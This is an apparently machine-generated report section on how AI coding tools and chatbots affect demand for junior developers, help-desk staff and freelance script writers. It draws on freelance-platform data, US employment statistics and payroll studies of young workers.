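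Learning about AI did not easily solve this problem for beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of junior vacancies requiring AI or machine-learning skills fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while the number of senior vacancies requiring them fell by only 9%.

Employers put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail in the junior jobs that remain. This finding is less secure because Westby and colleagues compare each skill with a forecast based on its trend over the previous year. For interpersonal communication, the forecast was that no employer would ask for it in a junior vacancy by November 2023.

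The shift away from juniors was greatest at the largest employers, where junior vacancies fell by about 20% relative to senior ones, compared with 13% at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that large firms are also more likely to adopt AI. But large technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so the gap between large and other firms does not by itself show that AI was responsible.

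### Specialisation as protection

Agents pass most of the command-line tests closest to scripting but fail three-quarters of OpenAI's assignments to write serving code. This suggests that people who write simple scripts are more exposed than professional programmers, but not all professionals are safe. Employers have cut back on hiring junior developers, who have usually studied for years.

A junior developer's tasks may explain AI's effect on her better than her training does. Westby and colleagues note that junior developers tend to get narrower, more routine assignments that are easier for a colleague to review. The same properties make a small script easy to hand over to AI. A graduate who spends her first year fixing small, well-described faults may be doing work much like a freelance scripter's, and her degree protects her only if her employer gives her work that requires it.

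Senior developers have fared better so far, but Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end in 2025, and OpenAI's agents have since become much more successful at tasks that take a professional several hours. Senior staff still decide what to build and take responsibility for whether it works. If agents keep improving, companies may need fewer people to do this work for each product.

Some less-specialised workers also have protection that a remote programmer lacks, because part of their work has to happen on site. But many people could learn to replace a broken network switch, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, on-site work protects a technician's job more than their pay. Fewer people know why a company's warehouse staff share one account, and that knowledge may make a technician more valuable, at least until somebody writes the reason down where an AI agent can find it. A freelancer who sells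 single scripts to strangers usually has neither on-site work nor this kind of local knowledge.

Westby and colleagues' results come closest to a direct comparison between developers and support staff. Junior vacancies held up better in the study's other computer and mathematical occupations, taken as a group, than in software development. These occupations include user support, where 74% of vacancies that stated an experience requirement in the year before ChatGPT's release set it at three years or less. They also include data scientists and other highly trained workers, so the result does not isolate help desks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the least specialised technical workers always lose out first.

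## Self-service and the freelance market for small coding jobs

Job advertisements cannot show how many small requests have stopped reaching technical workers. If the marketing team with 1,200 product photographs gets its renaming script from a chatbot, it doesn't call the help desk or post a job on a freelance site. This kind of self-service, in which people get a script or a fix from AI rather than from a technical worker, displaces workers without anyone losing a post, and freelancers notice only that fewer jobs appear.

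Some AI-written scripts do not replace a technical worker's labour. Suppose 100 office workers each get a script from AI this month. Without AI, 30 would have hired a freelancer, 20 would have asked the IT department, and 50 would have done the task by hand or left it undone. Only 50 of the scripts replaced technical workers' labour, so counting all 100 would make displacement look twice as large as it is.

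### Office workers who write code with AI

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients request on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the results. They cite an earlier OpenAI finding that, among work-related messages matching a particular occupation's tasks, 43.5% matched an occupation other than the user's own. This figure covers much more than code, since it would include a programmer who asks about a contract as well as an accountant who asks for a macro.

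Their own sample contains about 36,900 work-related and personal ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts between January 2025 and June 2026. Only 0.54% were mainly requests for scripts or small utilities, while 6.52% concerned customer service or technical support. People seem to use ChatGPT to help themselves with support questions far more often than with scripts. That 0.54% could still represent a large number of scripts, because ChatGPT has many more conversations than Upwork has job posts. The sample probably also misses much of the code that people get from dedicated coding agents.

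Organisations are building more for themselves too. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build the function with coding agents. It also cites a 2026 developer survey in which 77% of those who build in-house software wrote small scripts, but only 19% said they were replacing a paid vendor. These surveys are weak evidence of displacement, because the second covers people who can already program, and a company that builds its own tool may need more technical help than one that buys it.

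### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers have almost completely changed where they look for help. Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer programming questions, averaged 112,934 new questions a month in 2022. According to Malo and colleagues, it received 986 in September 2026, a fall of 99%.

The decline began before ChatGPT, with questions falling by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022. At that pace, however, the site would still have received about 77,000 questions in September 2026. Malo and colleagues also cite del Rio-Chanona and others, who found an additional drop relative to comparison forums after ChatGPT's release. AI is therefore the most likely cause of most of the later decline.

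The number of questions has fallen so far that both easy and hard ones must have declined, although easy ones might be expected to disappear first because a model can answer them more reliably. The monthly totals don't separate the two kinds, but if just one question in ten was hard in 2022, programmers asked about 11,300 hard questions a month. Even if all 986 questions in September 2026 were hard, the number of hard questions had fallen by at least 91%.

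Volunteers had answered these questions for free, so no one lost wages when the questions stopped. The site also served people who were writing their own code, not people who would have paid someone else to write it. Its decline shows that users will quickly abandon human help when AI is faster, but it can't show how many paid scripting jobs have disappeared.

### Repairing and securing what amateurs built

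If people keep using a script, writing it is only part of the cost. Malo and colleagues include the costs of checking software, moving data into it, running it, maintaining it and dealing with failures. AI has made the first version much cheaper, but has not necessarily reduced the other costs as much. For example, a product team at the software company Lucid built its own tool for researching customer accounts, and then faced code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance.

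Some of these problems create work for technicians. An accounts clerk's invoice script might stop working when a supplier changes its file format. The script might also contain the password to the accounts system in plain text, where anyone who opens the script can read it. Technicians would have neither problem to fix if the clerk still added up the invoices by hand.

Whether repair work makes up for the lost scripting work depends on how often clients' own scripts need paid repair. Suppose freelancers used to write 60 scripts a month for a group of clients, at two hours each, or 120 hours in all. With AI, the clients now make 300 scripts themselves. If 5% of those need three hours of paid repair, freelancers get 45 hours of work. More than 13% would have to need repair for freelancers to get back to 120 hours.

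The repairs may also go to different people. Finding a fault in a stranger's code can take more skill than writing a short script, and finding some faults requires knowledge of the subject rather than of programming. In a case Malo and colleagues describe, a physicist supervising a coding agent noticed an invalid physical calculation even though the code had passed its numerical tests, and a freelance scripter would probably have missed it.

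Freelancers who mostly check AI's work may find it harder to keep the skills that checking requires. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that the market is paying less for freelancers' skills while the pressure to earn discourages them from learning anything in depth, and that each problem makes the other worse. This risk is plausible, but the effect has not yet been measured.

### Why freelance markets react early

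A client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs, while an employer who needs less of a technician's help must decide what to do with someone who has an employment contract and several other duties. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives this difference as a reason to look for early effects on freelance platforms, where jobs are short and clients specify the work in advance. Freelancers often complete several projects a month, so a change in demand can quickly affect their earnings.

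Prices in the freelance market are also visible. A client who sees bids of $60 for a script can immediately compare them with the cost of asking a chatbot, whereas a script written inside a company has no price to compare.

The platforms also keep records of posts, bids and contracts, which lets researchers distinguish a fall in requests from a rise in competition.

### Fewer requests for code and for writing

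*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) uses job posts from a large global freelance platform to compare demand for work that AI could automate with demand for work that depends more on manual skills, such as video editing. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the automatable work had fallen by 21% relative to posts for the more manual work.

The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an analysis of 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Posts for writing jobs fell by 30%, those for software and web development by 21%, and those for engineering by 10%. Freelancers sent 8.6% more applications for each remaining automatable job.

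The figure for software may overstate AI's effect because a wider slump had already begun. Malo and colleagues report that an index of advertisements for software developers had fallen from 234 in February 2022 to 143 by the time ChatGPT appeared.

Client budgets for the remaining automatable jobs rose by 5.7%, but this doesn't mean that freelancers were paid more for the same work. Xinrong Zhu, one of the three researchers, suggests in a piece for Imperial College London that AI mainly replaced simpler, shorter jobs. If clients post five jobs at $50 and five at $150, the average budget is $100. If two of the $50 jobs disappear, the average rises to $112.50, although no job pays more than before. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites similar evidence from Teutloff and colleagues, who found that among jobs AI can replace, such as writing and translation, short-term work declined most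 sharply.

#### Contracts and earnings in writing

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked individual freelancers on Upwork. In the six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations got about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less, compared with those in less affected occupations. The exposed group did work such as copyediting and proofreading, so these results are weak evidence about coding jobs.

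The 2% is much smaller than the fall in posts that Demirci and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Many posts never lead to a contract, and the clients least likely to hire may have been the first to try AI instead. The platforms, occupations and comparison groups may also differ.

Experienced freelancers with good records lost more income than others in the same occupation. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* reports that each additional 1% of past earnings was associated with a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. At that rate, a freelancer who had earned 10% more than a colleague would lose another 17% of her income. That is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5%, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. In a Brookings article, the researchers suggest that AI helped weaker freelancers produce work close to that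 of the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra.

#### Mixed results for coding

Other studies have produced different results for coding work. Nan, Li, Tan and colleagues (2023) found that labour demand, labour supply and completed transactions all fell in both text-related and programming-related freelance markets after ChatGPT's release.

Research by Yiu, Seamans and Raj on 312,143 freelancers, described in Knowledge at Wharton, found a weaker effect on demand for software development and data analysis. But many more people bid for this work, especially outside the United States. AI may have helped them overcome gaps in their English or training. Skilled freelancers responded by shifting their bids from jobs worth over $1,000 towards cheaper ones. Someone who sells small scripts could therefore face new competition both from beginners and from professionals who used to ignore such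 jobs.

Work involving AI has grown, but from a very low level. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2025), a separate study of Freelancer.com, examined 1.8 million posts from January 2022 to April 2024. After ChatGPT's release, daily posts for AI-related jobs rose by an average of 0.03 each day, while daily posts for other jobs fell by 1.18, about forty times as much. AI-related jobs made up only 1.7% of posts in that period. The decline in other jobs may have causes besides AI, but there were far too few new AI projects to offset it.

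### When AI stops helping a trade

The 2025 review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* concluded that AI was more likely to replace freelance language work and to help freelancers with technical work. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) offers an explanation for this difference, which also suggests that the help may be temporary.

One study used monthly data from a global freelance platform between May 2022 and October 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, translators did less work and earned less, while web developers did more work and earned more. In the study's model, AI reduces the time freelancers need for each job, but it also shrinks the market because clients can do more for themselves.

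In a simplified example, nine identical freelancers sell small web jobs. The price of a job is *M* − *Q*, where *M* is the most any client would pay and *Q* is the total number of jobs the freelancers do. Each job takes a freelancer time worth *c*. If each freelancer chooses how many jobs to do given how many the others do, then in the standard solution each does (*M* − *c*) ÷ 10 jobs.

| | Most a client would pay (*M*) | Cost per job (*c*) | Jobs per freelancer | Price per job | Each freelancer's earnings after costs |
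|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $40 | 6 | $46 | $36 |
| Early AI | $95 | $25 | 7 | $32 | $49 |
| Better AI | $70 | $20 | 5 | $25 | $25 |

Early AI saves freelancers $15 per job and lowers the most a client would pay by only $5, so freelancers earn more. Better AI saves them another $5 but lowers the most a client would pay by $25, so they earn less than they did before AI. Qiao and colleagues call the point where further progress starts to hurt freelancers the inflection point. Prices fall at both stages, so falling prices alone don't show that a trade has passed this point.

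Qiao and colleagues tested the idea by adding eleven freelance markets and comparing the effects of ChatGPT's first version with those of GPT-4. Some markets gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained at first and then lost. As the model predicts, none lost at first and then gained. This gives the theory some support, but the test covered only two releases within a few months.

#### Have web developers passed the inflection point?

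Web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. AI has also become much better at web development. In Vibe Code Bench, models build web applications from short specifications. Malo and colleagues report that nine recent models scored between 86% and 92% on tests of whether the applications' functions worked. A client who wants a simple site can now get much further without a developer than in 2023.

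However, mobile development's share of posts rose by 2.27 percentage points over the same year, so some clients may have wanted apps instead of websites. The model is also about developers' earnings, which may not fall when their share of posts does. Demirci and colleagues found fewer software posts in 2023, while Qiao and colleagues found that web developers were still earning more.

Simple websites have probably passed the inflection point, because clients can describe them briefly and see whether they work. The evidence is much less clear for larger projects. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the earnings comparison with data from 2025 and 2026, and separate small jobs from large ones.

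### More competition on price

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, asked whether clients still care who does the work. They studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used a statistical model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts based on her posted hourly rate and her background, including education, experience, skills and past reviews. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release across categories with different levels of AI exposure.

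In the most exposed categories, a freelancer's background became about 7.8% less important for predicting contracts, relative to a category with no exposure, while price became about 1.1% more important. The effects grew over the period. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and freelancers with strong backgrounds lost part of their advantage.

Siddiq and Zhang had most profile information and all hourly rates only as of March 2026, so they could not observe exactly what clients had seen in earlier years. Their data also left out freelancers who had closed their accounts. If those freelancers were mainly the ones who had lost the most work, the study could understate the damage. It also combines coding with writing, accounting and other work, so the effect on scripting jobs could be larger or smaller than the overall effect it reports.

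Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com with bids between $30 and $250, which are a closer match for simple scripting. Freelancers apply for these jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models, a tailored proposal showed that the applicant had read the request and made an effort, which helped predict whether she would complete the job successfully. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved her chance of being hired as much as lowering her bid by $26.

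AI made it easy for any freelancer to write a tailored proposal. Clients became much less willing to pay extra for such proposals, which no longer predicted whether a freelancer would succeed. Galdin and Silbert used data from before language models to simulate a market in which proposals give clients no information about ability. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The simulation excludes any effect of AI doing the coding, so AI could reduce what freelancers earn even on jobs that clients still want a person to do.

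Clients who know how fast AI works may also refuse to pay for the hours a job used to take. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, too few to show how common this is. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. The study concludes that when clients have the same tools, the shorter time sets the price. If a script now takes 20 minutes instead of two hours, a freelancer who charges $30 an hour would receive $10 instead of $60 and need six times as many jobs to earn the same.

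### Small scripts on Upwork in 2026

Chin and colleagues provide the newest figures for small scripting jobs. Upwork's "Scripts & Utilities" category covers scripts, focused automation and programs that collect data from websites. Its share of all posts fell by about a quarter in one year.

| Upwork category | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
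|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 0.66% | 0.37% | −44% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Scripts and utilities | 1.34% | 0.99% | −26% |
| Network and system administration | 0.94% | 0.80% | −15% |
| Software testing | 8.12% | 8.70% | +7% |
| Customer service and technical support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

The number of script jobs probably fell along with their share. For the number to have stayed the same, total posts would have had to rise by about 35%. Such growth is unlikely, because Malo and colleagues report that the value of work sold on Upwork fell by 3.6% over a similar period.

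Self-service is a likely reason for the decline, but the data don't prove it. Across 63 categories, work that was relatively common in ChatGPT use tended to lose share on Upwork between early 2023 and late 2025, but 20 categories did not follow this pattern. Scripts may be one of them, since they lost share even though they are less common in ChatGPT use than on Upwork. People may be getting scripts from coding agents instead, or clients may be including them in larger projects. The growth in testing and technical support is consistent with the idea that AI-made software needs checking and repair, though both categories include much other work.

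#### Rates and budgets

Chin and colleagues compare AI-related posts with others in the same category and month, but don't report hourly rates for scripts separately. The AI-related posts offered hourly rates only about 1.5% higher and fixed budgets 52% higher, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The extra money therefore comes mainly from larger projects. Someone who sells two-hour scripts would benefit only if she could win and complete such projects.

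Earlier Upwork research, which Chin and colleagues summarise, found that small, separate tasks done with AI were becoming more common but less well paid. This suggests that freelancers can still find small jobs but may earn less from each one. The research also found growing demand for more complex services, including supervising AI and correcting its output.

#### What clients spend

Freelance marketplaces are moving away from small jobs. Upwork (2026) reported $914 million of work sold in the third quarter and described a shift towards more complex work and larger clients. Fiverr is also concentrating on more complex projects, according to Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). Malo and colleagues report that Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year and its marketplace revenue by 15.5%, while spending per buyer rose. These changes are consistent with clients with small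 jobs leaving first.

Self-service is one possible reason, and changes in online search are another. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that Fiverr's managers blame these changes for reducing visits to the site and expect the problem to continue into 2027. A client who never finds Fiverr may hire someone elsewhere.

Company accounts give more direct evidence of whether clients replaced freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, for firms that paid freelance marketplaces in the first half of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' total spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms spent nothing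 on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2025.

Some of that fall would have happened without AI. The sample included only firms that were using freelancers at the start, which made a decline likely, because a firm that hired a freelancer for a project in spring 2022 might have had no reason to hire another three years later.

Stevens tries to isolate AI's effect by comparing firms that relied heavily on freelancers with those that did not. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI, while the next group spent 30 cents more. The heaviest users of freelancers also had the most room to cut back, and their spending had already changed relative to other firms before ChatGPT. The estimates also leave out employees' time. If an employee now spends half an hour making a script that a freelancer used to write,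 the firm pays for that half-hour through her salary.

### From freelancers to employees

Freelance data are better evidence of which tasks clients stop buying than of how many employees will lose their jobs. If paid requests for scripts fall by 26%, a freelancer who sells nothing else loses about a quarter of her work. A junior administrator who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on scripts loses about one hour, which her manager can easily fill with other work. In a large team, however, these hours can add up to a post that the company leaves unfilled.

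Employees know their organisation, have more legal protection than most freelancers, and don't have to compete with dozens of new bidders every week. These differences should make job losses slower and perhaps smaller among employees. They protect existing staff more than applicants, who have to compete for each job much as freelancers do.

A healthy freelance market would not prove that employees' jobs are safe. A company might leave a junior technical post empty and pay a freelancer for the few tasks that AI cannot do. Freelance work would then increase because the company employs fewer people.

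## What employment records show

The United States had slightly more help-desk technicians in 2025 than in 2023, while the number of computer programmers fell by about a fifth. Payroll records that run to June 2026 show fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no similar decline among experienced workers. These records are better than freelance data for following people with regular jobs, but the published results don't separate help-desk staff from the accountants, receptionists and chief executives in the same exposure group.

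### Official job counts

The 2025 figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose counts include self-employed workers. The 2023 figures are approximate. Each is the projected change in the number of jobs from 2023 to 2033, as given in GIXtools' *10-year forecast shows growth in network architect jobs while sysadmin roles shrink*, divided by the Bureau's projected percentage change. For example, the Bureau expected user support to gain 37,200 jobs, or 5.1%, which implies a 2023 total of about 37,200 ÷ 0.051 = 729,000.

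| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 (approximate) | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer user support specialists | 729,000 | 750,600 | +3% |
| Computer network support specialists | 152,700 (2024) | 152,500 | None |
| Computer programmers | 140,000 | 110,800 | −21% |
| Software developers | 1,697,000 | 1,717,800 | +1% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 205,000 | 187,600 | −9% |
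| Web developers | 94,000 | 87,400 | −7% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 338,000 | 323,600 | −4% |

User support and programming have almost the same exposure on the 2023 ratings, yet user support grew and programming shrank. User support, which has the lowest entry requirements, also did better than testing, web development and administration. AI may still have slowed its growth. The table starts after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether any of these trends changed when language models arrived.

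### Employer and household surveys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its employment counts mainly from a survey of employers. The survey samples about 1.1 million workplaces from unemployment insurance records, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). It leaves out the self-employed, whom the Bureau adds from another source. Household surveys ask people about their own work, so they can include freelancers who have no employer to report them.

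Employer and household surveys can give different totals even for ordinary employees. A technician who works part-time at two schools counts as two jobs in an employer survey, but usually as one person in a household survey. Job descriptions can also differ, because employers describe the work in one survey and households in the other. A company might report someone as a "support technician" who describes himself in a household survey as a systems engineer.

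Employment counts for the same occupation can differ widely between sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 882,300 computer support specialists in 2024, including both user and network support. Data USA, a website that repackages official statistics, gives 691,082 for the same year, apparently from a household survey. For programmers, the Bureau's count is the lower one. It counted 121,200 in 2024, while Fortune (2025) put the number at roughly 350,000, about half of a peak of more than 700,000. Fortune's figures also appear to be household data, since they use 12-month averages. Many people who call themselves programmers may have jobs that their employers report as software development.

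Both sources show a steep fall in programming employment, which Fortune reports as 27.5%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than the number of programmers. Mixing the two kinds of survey would produce false trends. For example, comparing Data USA's 2024 figure with the Bureau's 2025 figures would make it look as if computer support had grown by almost a third in one year.

The employer survey is also slow to show sudden changes. Its May 2025 estimates pool six rounds of responses, the earliest from November 2022. With equal weighting, a 12% cut in help-desk staff that appeared only in the two latest rounds would lower the published total by just 4%. The Bureau's method gives some responses more weight than others, but the estimates could still partly hide a recent fall in help-desk jobs. These estimates also predate the agents that now pass most command-line tests.

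### When programmers become developers

A company can reduce its number of programmers without dismissing any. If it asks a programmer to start designing features as well as coding them, and changes her title to match, the statistics will show one fewer programmer and one more developer.

The number of programmers fell by about 29,000 between 2023 and 2025, while the number of developers rose by about 21,000. Developers are so much more numerous that reclassifying a fifth of all programmers as developers would increase the number of developers by less than 2%. The two occupations together shrank by less than 1%. Changes in job title could therefore explain most of the decline in programmers, although the totals cannot show how many people changed title and how many lost their jobs.

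The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects such shifts to continue. In its list of factors affecting each occupation, it notes that other computer occupations are doing more of the programming at computer systems design firms, which employ almost a third of programmers. It also notes that administrators' duties are moving to software developers and to "DevOps" engineers, who combine programming with running the systems.

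The 21% fall is a poor measure of displacement among less-specialised workers because it describes a small, well-educated occupation whose members can often move into a larger, related one. A help-desk technician whose job disappears would find that move much harder.

### Projections to 2035

In August 2026 the Bureau published new projections for the next ten years. The reasons in the table come from the previous edition, which listed no specific factor for testers or web developers.

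| Occupation | Projected change, 2025–35 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +10.2% (+174,700) | More products contain software or connect to the internet |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | +5.7% (+10,600) | None listed |
| Web developers | +3.8% (+3,300) | None listed |
| Computer network support specialists | +1.2% (+1,900) | Cloud services and outsourcing limit growth |
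| Computer user support specialists | −3.5% (−26,200) | Chatbots and other automated tools solve most users' problems |
| Network and computer systems administrators | −4.1% (−13,200) | Automation, and other occupations taking over duties |
| Computer programmers | −7.3% (−8,100) | Automation, and other occupations doing more programming |
| All US occupations | +3.5% | n/a |

The outlook for support staff has worsened quickly. For 2023 to 2033, the Bureau expected user support jobs to grow by 5.1% and network support jobs by 7.3%. A year later, it expected user support jobs to shrink by about 4%. It also cut its growth projection for software developers from 17.9% to 10.2%. Projected growth across all occupations fell only from 4.0% to 3.5%, so a gloomier view of the whole economy explains little of these revisions.

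Even so, a loss of 26,200 jobs over ten years is small compared with normal turnover. In the previous edition, the Bureau expected about 50,500 openings a year for computer support specialists, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. If the projection is right, beginners will still find many openings on help desks.

The projection could easily be too optimistic, because it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), which assumes full employment in 2035, if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the economy would produce more with the same number of jobs and the projections would not change. Jobs would shift between industries if AI raised productivity more in some than in others, but the Bureau says it has no data from which to estimate those differences, so it keeps to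 historical patterns.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics accounts for AI in its projections through research on individual occupations. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff consider language models and agents but generally adjust a projection only when there is convincing evidence of a change. Many of the jobs may already be gone by then. Slides from the National Academies describe the Bureau's methods as "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". The projections are best read as a scenario in which employers adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted earlier technologies.

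### Payroll records for young workers

Payroll data are more recent than the official counts and include workers' ages. The most detailed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

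ADP assigns each job title to an occupation. The researchers rank the occupations by exposure, using a version of the 2023 ratings in which GPT-4 judged the tasks, and divide them into five groups. User support specialists, customer service representatives, administrators and programmers are all in the most exposed fifth.

Across all ages, the study finds no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

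The headline figure of 19% comes from these two changes. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed occupations would now have 89 and the less exposed ones 110:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in less exposed work, such as caring for patients at home. Without that growth, the gap would be 11%. The 19% is therefore not the share of young people in exposed occupations who lost their jobs.

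The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025, so the gap has continued to widen. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths was about 10% higher in June 2026 than in November 2022.

#### Hiring and departures

Employers have reduced the number of young workers they employ mostly by hiring fewer. Since 2022, hiring and departure rates have both fallen across the sample. Among young workers, the drop in the departure rate was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but the drop in the hiring rate was larger.

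Employment can fall even when fewer people leave, if hiring drops by more than departures do. For example, a group of help desks might employ 100 young technicians. In a normal year, 40 leave and the employers hire 40 replacements. If 35 leave the next year but the employers hire only 25, employment falls to 90.

Young workers also leave the age group when they turn 26, even if they keep their jobs. The researchers found that neither this nor switching between exposed and less exposed occupations had changed enough to explain the gap. Using different data, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that slower hiring also explains most of the decline in junior jobs at firms that adopt generative AI.

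#### Automated and assisted use

The decline is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by total Claude use, the share of automated use and the share of assisted use, considering all three together. Where the automated share was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower, or about 8 points lower with newer usage data. The association weakened steadily with age and was close to zero for workers over 50. A higher share of assisted use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

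This pattern is some of the study's best evidence that AI contributes to the decline, since a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it. But the categories of assisted and automated use are misleading for help-desk staff, because the user may not be a technician. If an accountant repairs a macro herself after Claude explains it, that counts as assisted use, even though the help desk has lost a request. A technician who pastes in a broken script, reports the next error and gets another correction is still doing the job, but this counts as automated use.

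#### Base pay

The study finds little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. Averages could hide a fall in pay if employers stopped hiring low-paid beginners, since the remaining workers would earn more on average. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Young people's starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. The differences in both groups were small compared with the change in employment.

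One possible explanation is that employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary. Another is that AI removes easy tasks from some jobs and hard tasks from others, which would push pay in opposite directions. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions, which could matter for support agents who earn much of their income from performance bonuses.

### Developers, customer service and jobs without degree requirements

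The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly employment updates for a few occupations. By July 2026, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release. It had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown among older developers. Employment of customer service representatives followed a similar pattern, falling noticeably up to age 30 and growing above that age.

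Among stock clerks, who are much less exposed to generative AI, age made little difference to employment. Employment grew more among young home health aides than among older ones. Employers have therefore not become less willing to hire young workers in every kind of job.

The customer service result is more relevant to first-line support, because customer service work consists largely of answering routine questions and seldom requires a degree. But it also includes billing, returns and complaints, and doesn't include looking after equipment, which many technicians do.

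Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a college degree. Employment in these occupations grew overall but fell in the most exposed ones. The gap between more and less exposed jobs was visible up to age 30, a higher age than in the study as a whole. They suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. If so, a help-desk technician with eight years' experience could be more vulnerable than an equally experienced developer.

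However, user support specialists probably don't belong to the low-degree group. Close to half of them have a bachelor's degree, which is too many for that group and too few for the study's other group, in which more than 70% have one. The result shows that the decline extends beyond graduate professions, but it does not measure what happened on help desks.

### Weak points and replies

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) stress in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that these patterns are descriptive, and that the data alone cannot show how much of them AI caused.

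#### Trends before ChatGPT

Young workers in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before November 2022. The most exposed fifth gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hurt jobs that people could not do from home. It has since lost about 30 points. Some of that loss was inevitable once the pandemic ended.

The researchers reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The decline continued for more than three years afterwards. About 13 points of the 30-point decline only cancelled the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took these occupations below where they started. This answers the claim that the whole decline is a return to normal well, but it does not identify what caused the other 17 points.

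The timing of the decline also suggests that AI did not cause all of it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says a February 2026 update found that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes.

#### Education and other controls

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so the researchers tested whether these differences could explain the gap. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using firms with records since 2018. The gap between these groups is about 18 percentage points. The 19% above comes from a different comparison.

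| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap at ages 22 to 25 (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

With all three controls, the gap shrinks to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant. The data are then compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. Controlling for education accounts for almost all of the reduction in the gap.

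The researchers answer that education may be part of how AI affects jobs. Language models are good at applying written knowledge, which is also what colleges teach. If AI hurts young graduates for that reason, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. If something else hurt them, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, controlling for education correctly removes that influence. The two estimates therefore give a range, and the data cannot show which end is closer to the truth.

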